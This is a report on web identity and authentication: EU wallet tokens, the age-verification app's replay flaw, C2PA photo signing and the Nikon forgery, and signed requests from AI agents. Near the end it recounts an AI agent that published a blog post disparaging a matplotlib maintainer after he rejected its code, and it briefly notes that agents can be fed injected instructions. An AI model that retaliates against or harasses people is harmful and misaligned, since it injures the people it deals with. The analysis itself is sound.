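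A key that protects Alice against copying can also be used to track her, because her document carries the same key and state signature wherever she shows it. Two sites that compare records can tell that she visited both. The state can prevent this by issuing a batch of copies, each with a different key and signature, and the wallet can show each copy only once. A site can then refuse any copy it has already seen. But the issuer made the copies, so it can still recognise Alice if a site passes one back. Porcelli also cites research showing that a malicious issuer can hide traces in the values it signs.

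A zero-knowledge presentation solves this problem. The phone proves that it holds a valid document, signed by the state and not revoked, without revealing the document itself. One published method does this in under a second on a phone and requires no change by the issuer. Even the issuer can't link one proof to another. Each proof must still incorporate the site's nonce, or Mallory could replay it.

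With perfect unlinkability, a site can't tell whether two proofs came from the same document, so it can't tell whether Alice has visited a hundred times or lent her phone to a hundred people. A nullifier would let the site count proofs from the same document, but the Commission's zero-knowledge specifications leave out pseudonyms. The published method must also disclose at least one detail from the document, and the Commission's sample wallet app doesn't enable the feature.

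### The age-check app

The Commission has moved faster on the narrower problem of proving that somebody is old enough to use a website. It announced on 15 April 2026 that an age-verification app was ready (European Commission, *European age verification app to keep children safe online*, 2026). Two weeks later it urged member states to make the app available everywhere before the end of the year (Reuters, *EU urges fast rollout of age-verification app to protect minors online*, 2026). Countries don't have to comply, because this was a recommendation and not a regulation (PPC Land, 2026).

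Alice shows the app her passport or identity card once. A provider then gives her a batch of signed statements that she is over 18, which she can show to websites without revealing her name or date of birth. A statement she shows directly is for one use only. The Commission prefers a zero-knowledge version, which she can use repeatedly until it expires. Sites that check only her age don't have to register.

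The day after the announcement, the security consultant Paul Moore said he had broken the app in less than two minutes. The Commission acknowledged that the app needed further improvement, according to the Brussels Times' *European Commission still needs to tinker with age verification app*. Kiorri's *The EU's age-verification app* (2026) reports that the Commission released a patch and said the flaws belonged to the prototype stage.

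TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* reports that Moore then got past the July release too. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the app let a browser replay the same "over 18" proof repeatedly with no new check. Moore presented this in a video on X, which is weaker evidence than a full audit, but the Commission's patch in April suggests that his earlier findings were real.

Cybersecurity News blames a design that doesn't tie the proof to a real user's identity. But a proof can resist replay without naming anyone if it uses a device key and a fresh nonce, and the site checks both. These checks wouldn't stop an adult from proving his age on a minor's behalf, and unlinkable proofs would make it hard for a site to notice if he did this for many minors.

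heise online's *EU age verification app* quotes academics with broader objections. The cryptographer Anja Lehmann sees little use in a separate app that departs from established standards on important security points. Tibor Jager of the University of Wuppertal calls the check "trivial to circumvent", because users can appear to be outside the EU, where the rules don't apply. Better cryptography wouldn't fix that weakness, which comes from the law's limited reach.

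The Commission still wants more age checks. In September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would extend them to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with the wallet as the long-term method, according to Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*.

### Signing a token without seeing it

In the schemes so far, the issuer sees what it signs, so it can recognise a batch copy later. The blind signature, which David Chaum invented in 1982, prevents this by letting an issuer sign a number without seeing it.

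Suppose an issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. With these numbers, raising a number to the 7th power undoes raising it to the 3rd, as long as everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. Alice's browser picks the token 5 and a random number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7.
2. The issuer raises 7 to its secret power, gets a remainder of 28 and sends that back. The 2³ hidden inside has become a plain 2.
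3. The browser divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. A website receives 5 and 14. It calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the two pairs, because other tokens with other random numbers would also have given 7. Real issuers use numbers hundreds of digits long.

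Privacy Pass, an internet standard that Cloudflare and Apple use, carries tokens like these to websites. Its designers wanted to spare users of Tor, a network that hides their internet address, from repeated CAPTCHAs. Existing issuers give out tokens for solving a puzzle or owning a genuine device, but none verifies that the recipient is a person.

### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli proposes joining Privacy Pass to the European wallet in a system called the Clear Human Web. Nobody has built it yet, although most of its parts exist. Each issuer would use a new signing key in each period, such as a month.

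Once per period, Alice's browser asks an issuer for tokens. Her wallet proves that it holds her state-issued details without revealing any of them, and gives the issuer a pseudonym the wallet uses only with that issuer. The issuer checks that the document is valid, notes how many tokens the pseudonym has received, and blindly signs more until the pseudonym reaches its quota, *k*. When Alice visits a site, her browser sends one token. The site checks the signature, rejects the token if it has seen it before, and opens a session in which she can read without using another. At the end of the period the issuer's key changes and any unused tokens expire.

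Only the issuer requests anything from the wallet, so by Porcelli's reading of the rules, only the issuer has to register. People who publish sites can also get a token for their web address. It shows that a person is responsible for the site, but not that a person wrote its content.

The quotas limit how many visitors Alice can appear to be. Let *N* be the number of sessions she can open on one site in one period, and let *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on be the quotas of the issuers that the site accepts. Then

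*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

If a site accepts two issuers with quotas of 5 and 3, Alice can open at most 8 sessions there, because each session requires a new token from an accepted issuer and no issuer signs more than its quota.

The site can also limit how much Alice reads in each session. If it allows 60 pages an hour and sessions last 24 hours, she, or a program using her tokens, can fetch at most 8 × 60 × 24 = 11,520 pages in the period. That would slow down a company trying to copy a large site, though it might not stop it.

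In practice the quota would have to be much higher than 8, because tokens work at any participating site and Alice's quota has to cover all her browsing. If she opens 50 sites a day, she needs about 1,500 tokens a month, and she could use them all on one site to appear as 1,500 different visitors. That limit helps somewhat against mass scraping but doesn't protect a poll. Porcelli's long-term design replaces the tokens with a zero-knowledge proof and a separate pseudonym for each site, which would limit each person to one visitor per site.

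### Two conditions for the limit

The formula holds only if every accepted issuer is honest. An issuer that signs without checking documents or counting tokens lets any number of machines into every site that accepts it, until whoever maintains the list of issuers removes its key.

Each person must also have just one pseudonym at each issuer, but the Commission's current design requires wallets to let people hold several at the same service and delete them when they like. With three at each issuer, Alice could open 24 sessions instead of 8. She could also get more pseudonyms by running more than one wallet. The Commission's designers consider a limit on pseudonyms necessary in the long run, but their current method doesn't support one.

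An issuer could count documents instead of pseudonyms, because it sees Alice's signed document each time she asks for tokens. But this works only if the issuer can recognise the document when it sees it again, which the single-use copies described above are designed to prevent. Until wallets offer a way to count people without recognising them, better privacy for Alice weakens the limit on Mallory.

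### Tokens tied to a site

A stored token isn't tied to any site. If Alice spends one at site A, a dishonest owner of A can present it at site B, which will let the owner in because it hasn't seen the token before. Blind signatures don't prevent this kind of replay attack. Porcelli points out that the replay reveals nothing about Alice and that the formula still holds, because B counts the session as one of hers. But B has admitted someone Alice never vouched for. A popular site could collect many tokens this way, much as a popular site in 2010 could have shown its visitors somebody else's CAPTCHAs.

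Binding prevents this because site B can insist on a token made for B alone. Alice's browser then has to ask the issuer for a new token when she arrives. The issuer can't see which site the token is for, but it learns when she visits a new one. If it compares times with the site, it may be able to identify her.

Porcelli therefore makes stored tokens the default and offers tied tokens as an option. That seems right for reading news, where a false visitor does little harm but a record of what someone reads could do a lot. A site that holds votes would probably make tied tokens the default.

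Some tracking is possible either way. Sites and network operators still see Alice's internet address unless she uses Tor. If issuers are national, each token also reveals her country, which might identify her on a small site.

### PACT

A token can also be based on something other than an identity document. In June 2026 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, described PACT, a plan for anonymous credentials in web browsers. Cloudflare said it was working with leading browser makers on the protocol. According to Porcelli, PACT relies on something that is hard to get in large numbers, such as an established account, a subscription or a phone number. The company that provides it vouches for Alice, and her browser passes on that assurance to other sites without revealing who she is.

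This would include people who have no state document or don't want to use one for browsing. But Mallory can buy subscriptions at the same price as Alice. If each costs $10 a month, a thousand identities cost him $10,000 a month, and he doesn't have to find a thousand people. PACT therefore puts a price on each identity, as a CAPTCHA does, but doesn't check that each one belongs to a different person.

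Porcelli also objects that the draft protocol detects reuse by giving each credential one nullifier per period, which is the same at every site. Either sites can use it to track Alice across the web, or she can use the credential at only one site per period. Porcelli is promoting a rival design, whose nullifiers would differ from site to site, and the PACT drafts are early and may change. The drafts also allow for proofs based on signed identity documents, so the two approaches may converge.

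### Making it risky to rent

None of these schemes can distinguish renting from delegation. The Clear Human Web accepts both, and its only defence is that a person can't rent out more than their quota. Crawlers that sign their own requests are treated separately.

Cryptographers have proposed ways to make renting dangerous for the seller. Porcelli describes two:

- Tokens that reveal their owner's identity if somebody uses them more than a set number of times in one place.
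- Tokens that let a buyer steal the seller's secret if the seller helps him to use them.

With either kind of token, Alice would have to trust Mallory. He could expose her by using too many tokens, or take her secret and use it himself. In Idena, the buyer had to trust the seller, who could keep a copy of the key and empty the account after the sale.

As with Bussard and Bagga's protocol against terrorist fraud, the threat deters Alice only as much as she values the secret. If the secret belongs to a wallet that also opens her bank account, she has good reason not to rent. But someone who tricks her into helping could then take the secret too, and people who don't understand what they are renting out would lose the most. Many participants in Idena's pools were in that position.

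It is also unclear whether either idea would stop an authentication farm. If Alice uses a token on her own phone and then hands Mallory the open account, Mallory may never need her help with the token. Neither idea is part of Privacy Pass, and adding either to the Clear Human Web would require new cryptography in the wallet.

### People without a wallet

Anyone who can't get a European wallet can't get these tokens. Porcelli acknowledges that his design excludes residents of other countries and people without a suitable phone, and that later improvements wouldn't change this. The problem is larger outside Europe. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online.

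The phone may also have to be an approved one. The age app's developers planned to use Google's and Apple's services to check that the app and the device are genuine. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a public post on the project's website, opposes the plan. The checks make it harder to tamper with the app, but they could shut out people who use Android without Google's software, as reCAPTCHA's new requirement does. They would also make a public service in Europe depend on two American companies.

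Ozols says the Latvian wallet will be optional, but that would mean little if most sites asked for a token. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites use personhood credentials for extra features and keep the basic service open to everyone. They also suggest that issuers provide fallbacks for people whose circumstances change. Official fallbacks can still fail in practice, as they have in India's ration shops. Websites can provide one more easily, because letting in a few unverified readers does them little harm.

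### Who can cancel a credential, and who chooses the issuers

The state can cancel Alice's wallet document. Under Porcelli's design, she then can't get new tokens, but the ones she has stay valid until the period ends. With monthly periods, that could be anywhere from a few hours to a month. A longer period gives her more protection from a hostile government but also gives a thief longer to use stolen tokens. The long-term design doesn't remove the state's power to cut off her access to new tokens, and no private company has that kind of power over people who read the web today.

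The state can't see which sites Alice visits, even if it runs the issuer, but it can see that she has asked for tokens and how often. In a country that punishes people for what they read, asking for tokens could attract attention if few people use them. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials, because readers may come to dismiss anyone who doesn't have one.

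Whoever maintains the list of accepted issuers has a different kind of power. Porcelli leaves open whether there should be one European list, one per country or one per site. The managers of a single list could remove a dishonest issuer everywhere at once, but a mistake or political pressure could cut off millions of honest people just as quickly. If each site kept its own list, no one body would have that power, but small sites would probably copy the choices of a large company such as Cloudflare.

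Accepting more issuers reduces the power of each, as Adler and colleagues intended, but each added issuer also raises the limit in Porcelli's formula. If a site accepts issuers with quotas of 5 and 3 and then adds one with a quota of 4, the limit rises from 8 to 12 for anyone who can enrol with all three. The new issuer might also be dishonest. If the site later removes an issuer, it shuts out everyone who relies on that issuer alone, and people whose only credential comes from their own government may have no alternative.

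## Content Credentials: signed photographs and the Nikon revocation

Digital signatures can authenticate files as well as people. If a camera signs each photograph at the moment of capture, a newspaper can check that the picture came from that camera and not from an AI image generator. The main system for this, Content Credentials, follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on earlier projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support the standard in October 2023. Adobe's editing programs and some image generators also attach credentials to their files.

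### What the camera signs

Suppose Alice photographs a flooded street with such a camera:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes.
2. It writes a list of statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and perhaps the place.
3. It signs the hash and the statements with its private key and stores the signed record in the file.
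4. A newspaper's software computes the hash again from the file it received and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The public key comes with a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to an approved product. The newspaper's software accepts the certificate if the authority is on a list that C2PA maintains. If Alice crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record that lists the crop.

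A valid signature proves that a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It doesn't prove that the statements were true when the camera signed them, or that the street is where Alice says it is. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. C2PA also says that provenance alone can't show whether a picture is accurate.

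The signature may not cover the whole file either. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The standard lets manufacturers leave such data unsigned so that photographers can remove it later for privacy.

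### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, mainly for media organisations and creators who need people to trust their work. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would also sign images it had not just taken. One feature builds a new picture on top of an older one, and according to *Content Inauthentication*, the camera didn't check whether the older picture was authentic. Horshack first got a valid signature on a photograph taken with a camera that had no certificate. Some weeks later he got one on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

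C2PA's *FAQs* claims that faking Content Credentials "would require breaking current cryptographic standards", but he faked them without breaking any. The camera signed correctly with its own key, but it signed an image it should have rejected. An Aadhaar fingerprint reader that signs the scan of a rubber finger has the same weakness.

The standard allows for pictures made from other pictures. When a program combines them, it should check each original's credentials and record the result, because the finished file usually doesn't contain the originals and people who receive it can't repeat the check. If the camera skips this step, it still signs the new picture, and later readers can't tell that the check was skipped.

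Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported the next day. Later that month, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing photographs until they next connected to Nikon's cloud service. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could.

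The service is still not back. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, doesn't mention signing. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* confirmed in December that the service had not returned.

### What revocation does to honest photographs

Revoking a certificate means declaring it invalid before its expiry date. Nikon told its users that the credentials on their existing photographs "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Someone who had honestly photographed a news event in the first week therefore lost that proof, as did any forger. The photographer can't get a new signature, because it would have to date from when they took the picture.

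Trusted time-stamps can normally limit this damage. A separate authority signs a statement that a signature already existed at a certain time. If a thief steals a camera's key on 10 May and the maker revokes the certificate from that date, a photograph time-stamped in April should still pass. C2PA relies on time-stamps to keep signatures valid indefinitely. They would have helped Nikon's customers little, because the Z6III had the flaw from the day the service launched, so no date separated the genuine photographs from the forgeries.

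Revocation also works only if the checking software looks for it. PetaPixel reported that the available tools didn't do this by default, although Horshack's forgeries failed when he forced the check. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other checking sites still accepted his pictures. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, found in 2026 that one of Adobe's tools still showed an AI image signed by a Z6III as valid. Another tool showed the signature as invalid, and neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

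C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The standard only lets software check a certificate by asking an online server about it, which reveals to the server which certificate someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer to let the software download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals nothing about the picture, but the standard forbids this. Their objection is convincing, since the present rule can leave people with neither a revocation check nor the best available privacy.

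Some signatures stop validating even when nothing has been revoked. A picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

### Photographing a screen

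Mallory can photograph a screen displaying an AI-generated image, and even a camera with no flaws will sign the photograph, correctly certifying that the camera took it. Face scans have to detect the same presentation attack.

Sony's signing service uses depth information that the camera records at the moment of exposure, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a print or a screen. On 2 December 2026 Sony opened the service, previously only for news organisations, to individual photographers. Stout notes that the system can't always reach a decision. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that its report "does not verify whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

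Sony's claim that the technology can tell a real subject from a screen includes no error rates, and neither does Stout's report. Judging the depth check's accuracy would require an independent test like the one in Maryland for face liveness. The check can't help someone honestly photographing a flat subject, such as a painting or a leaked document. It also can't detect that Mallory staged a scene with actors, because the scene has as much depth as a real one.

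Apple took a different approach in September 2026 with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the phone signs the picture data at the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and add Apple's own signature. Signing at the sensor gives an attacker fewer chances to slip in an older picture, which was the problem with the Z6III. But developers discussing the design online pointed out that somebody could still photograph a screen.

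### Why a signed selfie doesn't show who sent it

Suppose a dating site asks Alice for a signed selfie to prove that she is real. The signature would make an injection attack harder, because an injected file wouldn't normally carry one.

But an ordinary signed photograph contains no nonce and isn't bound to any verifier. If Alice posts her selfie somewhere that preserves its credentials, Mallory can copy it and send it to the dating site as his own. C2PA couldn't prevent this replay attack without defeating its own purpose, because a newspaper's readers can check a photograph only if its credentials survive copying.

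A trusted time-stamp doesn't solve the problem, because it proves only that a signature existed by a certain time. The dating site needs to know that Alice took the picture after it asked for one. The camera's record of the time could help if the site trusts the camera's clock. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone can replace a file's time-stamp without detection, which could make an old photograph look newly signed.

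The site could instead ask Alice to hold up a piece of paper with a new number on it. The number would be a nonce, and the camera's signature would make it harder to add the number to the photo afterwards, but relays and renting would still work.

C2PA left photographers' identities out of the core standard to protect their privacy. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an optional extension that lets a named person prove control of a digital identity and record their role in making the file. The extension would tie Alice's name to her selfie, but it wouldn't show who uploaded it later. InfoQ reports that some developers doubted whether identity checks were the right use for Apple's feature. A signed photograph can strengthen a liveness check that supplies its own fresh challenge and compares the face with an earlier record, but by itself the photograph is evidence only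 of where the file came from.

### Photographs without credentials

Many genuine photographs reach their viewers without credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the credentials. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal. Mallory can therefore remove the record that identifies a picture as AI-generated, and Alice may lose the record that supports her photograph just by posting it.

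C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a code computed from the picture's general appearance, and it has to tolerate small changes, so it can't be as exact as a hash. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research showing that an attacker can craft a picture that inherits another picture's legitimate history this way.

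A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of anything, but people may not treat it that way. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust media without credentials, though it adds that it doesn't want to create a two-tier system. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, warned in a 2025 report that missing C2PA data can lower trust in a picture. That would hurt people with older cameras and people with good reason not to attach the data.

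### Photographers in danger

Human-rights activists were among the first to want such a system. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that his organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy photographs and video about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. Someone who films a government's crimes needs others to believe the footage, but may be in danger if the file reveals who made it.

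Leaving out the photographer's name doesn't always keep them anonymous. The record can include the time and place, although C2PA encourages makers to let users control what goes into it. If a camera uses the same certificate for every photograph, anyone who compares two files can also tell that one camera took both, much as websites could link visits by a wallet that always showed the same key. An activist who once published a picture under their own name could then be identified from an anonymous one.

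According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its own harms analysis that its system could cause people to lose control over their personal information and could lead to the suppression of speech. Apple promises its users anonymity, but developers objected that this depends on Apple's cloud. An activist would have to trust Apple and any government that could pressure it.

### Who decides which cameras to trust

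Anyone may use the C2PA standard without paying for a licence, but to get a certificate that checking tools will recognise, a maker has to enter its product in C2PA's conformance programme. The programme opened in June 2025, has two security levels and publishes a list of approved products. It replaces an interim arrangement, whose trust list C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Tools may still accept photographs signed under that arrangement, but C2PA expects them to mark the difference.

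The coalition that runs this programme includes companies whose products it approves. Golaszewski and colleagues list Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the participants. Sony co-chairs the steering committee, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined. A small camera maker or volunteer project therefore needs approval from a body in which much larger companies have the most influence.

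Approval has also involved little independent checking. According to a presentation summarised in Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), companies would at first declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues still described certification as largely self-reported, with no examination of a product's source code. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of the rest.

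Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher security level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photograph from the Pixel's camera app. The app's rating assumes that nobody has tampered with the phone, but Buchanan (2026) argues in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that its owner can do so by gaining full control of the device. Software updates can close some of the gaps, but he says they can't fix hardware weaknesses in phones already sold.

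Cost keeps some photographers out too. Sony charges $24.99 a year for the licence to sign photographs, which works on only ten camera models. One shareable report a month is free, but getting 30 costs another $7.99 a month. A freelancer who regularly needs reports would pay about $121 a year before tax, plus the price of the camera, which a newspaper can easily afford but a local activist may not.

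### Labelling laws

Governments are now pushing companies towards systems like this one, mostly to identify AI output. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. The act doesn't require ordinary cameras to sign their photographs.

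California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, goes further. It requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create, also from 2 August 2026. From 2027 it bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, which would address one of the main reasons credentials disappear. From 2028 makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of recording provenance in what they capture.

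Mallory can get around these laws by using a generator whose developer ignores them, or by removing the mark before he uploads the picture. California's camera rule should make signed photographs far more common, but it will also make unsigned ones look more suspicious, including those taken by people who switched signing off for their own safety.

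## Signed requests from AI agents

An AI agent can sign its requests to websites with the same kind of cryptography that a camera can use to sign photographs. Puzzles, face scans and credentials all make people prove that they are human. If legitimate bots identified themselves instead, people could perhaps browse without having to do so.

For decades a program identified itself to a website by its internet address and its user agent, a line of text naming the software. Neither is reliable now, because any program can copy another's user agent and cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare proposed signatures as a replacement in May 2025. That October the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group called Web Bot Auth to develop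 the idea.

### What an agent signs

Suppose Alice asks an AI agent to find her a train ticket, and a company runs the agent. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the working group's draft, describe a procedure like this:

1. The company publishes a public key at an address on its own website and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. When the agent requests a page from the railway's site, it writes a short list. The list includes the site's domain name, the address of the published key, the time of signing and the time at which the signature expires.
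3. The agent signs the list and sends it with the request.
4. The railway's site fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.

The site can then recognise the company's agents and admit, slow down or block them. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the list, but not who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It doesn't identify Alice either. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter excludes authenticating the person behind an agent.

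According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. The draft now requires sites to store each key with the address it came from. A site that stored only the keys might attribute Mallory's request to another company, which would have no way of noticing.

### How long a captured request works

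If Mallory captures one of the agent's requests, he can send it again, and the signature will still be valid until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours or less, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. The captured request will work only at the railway's site, because the signed list names that site. In Porcelli's design, by contrast, a dishonest site could use a visitor's stored token somewhere else.

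Until then, Mallory may be able to do more than repeat the original request. If the signature covers only the domain name, it is valid for any page or action on the site, such as submitting a form. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page's address, the type of request and a hash of any data it sends, but the draft makes all of these optional.

A nonce would prevent replays if the site stored each one until its signature expired. In their August version, Meunier and Major recommended that agents include a nonce. The version the group adopted in September leaves nonces to the general standard for signing web requests, although a site can still request one.

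The difficulty is storing all the nonces. A site that receives 10,000 signed requests a second would have to store 864 million nonces if signatures lasted 24 hours, but only 600,000 if they lasted a minute. A company with servers around the world would also have to share the list among them. Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces, which is why it wants signatures to expire so quickly. That is a reasonable compromise for reading pages, since Mallory gains little from fetching the same timetable twice. A site that sells tickets should ask for a nonce and a signature over the whole order.

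A stolen private key is more serious because Mallory can sign new requests with it. The draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the company can only remove it from its website. Other sites will keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies, which could take a day in the draft's example. But removing a key harms honest users less than Nikon's revocation did, because a request usually matters only when it arrives, while a photograph may need checking years later.

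### Who signs and who checks

The working group had planned to submit a finished specification in April 2026. It did not adopt its first draft until 1 September, according to the history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Some engineers had argued at the 2025 meeting that the group should first define the problem it was trying to solve.

Companies began using signed requests before there was a standard. Rijo reports that Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore sign their requests. Visa and Mastercard have built systems for purchases by AI agents on the same foundation. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some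 of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October without announcing it, but few of the agent's requests are signed yet. An unsigned request may therefore still come from one of these companies.

### Tokens that anyone can copy

The signature identifies the company, but the railway also needs to know that the agent is allowed to use Alice's account. Websites often handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets Alice give a program limited access without sharing her password. She approves the access, and the program receives a token to include with later requests.

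A bearer token works for anyone who has it, like a cinema ticket, so Mallory needs only a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession (PoP) Security Architecture* (Hunt, Richer and colleagues, 2014) explains that such tokens need protection in transit and in storage. It also describes a stricter alternative, the proof-of-possession token, which requires the program using it to show that it holds a cryptographic key. If the railway ties Alice's token to her agent's key and demands a fresh signature with each request, a stolen token is useless by itself. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (2026), a proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, would do this with the same kind of signature that Web Bot Auth uses.

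Reusing a signature undoes much of this protection. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a reused signature works like a token until it expires, and they tell agents to sign each request separately. Signing each request separately doesn't help if Mallory tricks the agent into making a request, because the agent will sign it with the correct key.

Many organisations don't yet have their agents sign requests. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% run their agents on shared API keys, which are secret codes that several programs use. Anyone who copies a key can use it, and the records may not show which agent did what.

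### Passing permission along

An agent may hand part of its job to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each step should narrow the permission and never widen it. If *P*₀ is the set of actions that Alice allows her agent, *P*₁ is what the agent allows a second one, and *P*₂ is what that one allows a third, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂

where ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. If Alice allows €200 for a train to Vienna, her agent may let a payment agent spend €120 on one particular ticket. It may not let the payment agent spend €250 or book a hotel.

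OAuth handles the first step well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets a site check a longer chain back to Alice. Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. In an example from Meunier and Major's August version, Alice's agent uses a browser that runs on another company's computers, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but they don't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

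Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers discussed this gap at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing delegation. Another draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), tries to cover agents with existing standards instead of new ones.

Even a complete chain would show only what Alice permitted. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that an attacker can slip new instructions to an agent whose credentials remain valid. The railway can still enforce the €200 limit, whatever the agent tries.

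### AgentKit

In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to AI agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that these agents can prove that a unique person is behind them without revealing who. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents, so a site could ask an agent for both payment and proof that a person is behind it.

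Proof of this kind is useful because agents are easy to create. The Defiant reports that the number of agents using ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agents, rose from 337 to nearly 130,000 in the first months of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many people were behind them. If Alice backs ten agents, a ticket site can use World's nullifiers to recognise them as one customer and sell her only one ticket.

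The site doesn't learn whether Alice knows what the agents are doing, whether she chose their instructions, or whether Mallory paid her for the backing. Many people in Idena's pools probably didn't know they had accounts, and a proof of unique backing would have looked the same for them as for anyone else.

Delegation might even make renting easier. An agent is supposed to work while Alice is away, so requiring World's face check each time would defeat its purpose. If her backing stayed valid for months, Mallory might have to pay her only once.

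### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Renée DiResta, one of the 32 researchers who proposed personhood credentials, argues in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that the web now needs "a morally and legally accountable person somewhere in the chain". She thinks this matters more than whether a human is typing.

Her main example is an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which offered code to matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping, looked up his personal website and called him weak, defensive and insecure. Its instructions had described it as a "scientific programming God". Shambaugh said the attack did him little harm, because he already had a public reputation and few people were reading the agent's posts. But he said it is impossible in practice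 to find out whose computer such an agent runs on.

His problem was that he had no one to hold responsible, and a test for humanness wouldn't have solved it. The blog post openly discussed an AI agent's code, so a test would only have confirmed what he could already read.

DiResta calls this problem attribution collapse, where nobody can tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, acting on their behalf or substituting its own judgement for theirs. She distinguishes it from Sybil collapse, where one person runs a thousand convincing agents and online votes or reviews become meaningless. She wants agents to show whom they act for and what they are authorised to do, and wants that person to be able to withdraw the authority.

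Existing tools would have given Shambaugh only part of this. With a Web Bot Auth signature, he could have blocked the agent's address, but the owner could have set up a new address. With AgentKit, a site could have recognised the owner's other agents and excluded them all without learning the owner's name. That may be enough for a website, but not for someone who wants compensation, because a nullifier doesn't identify the person to sue.

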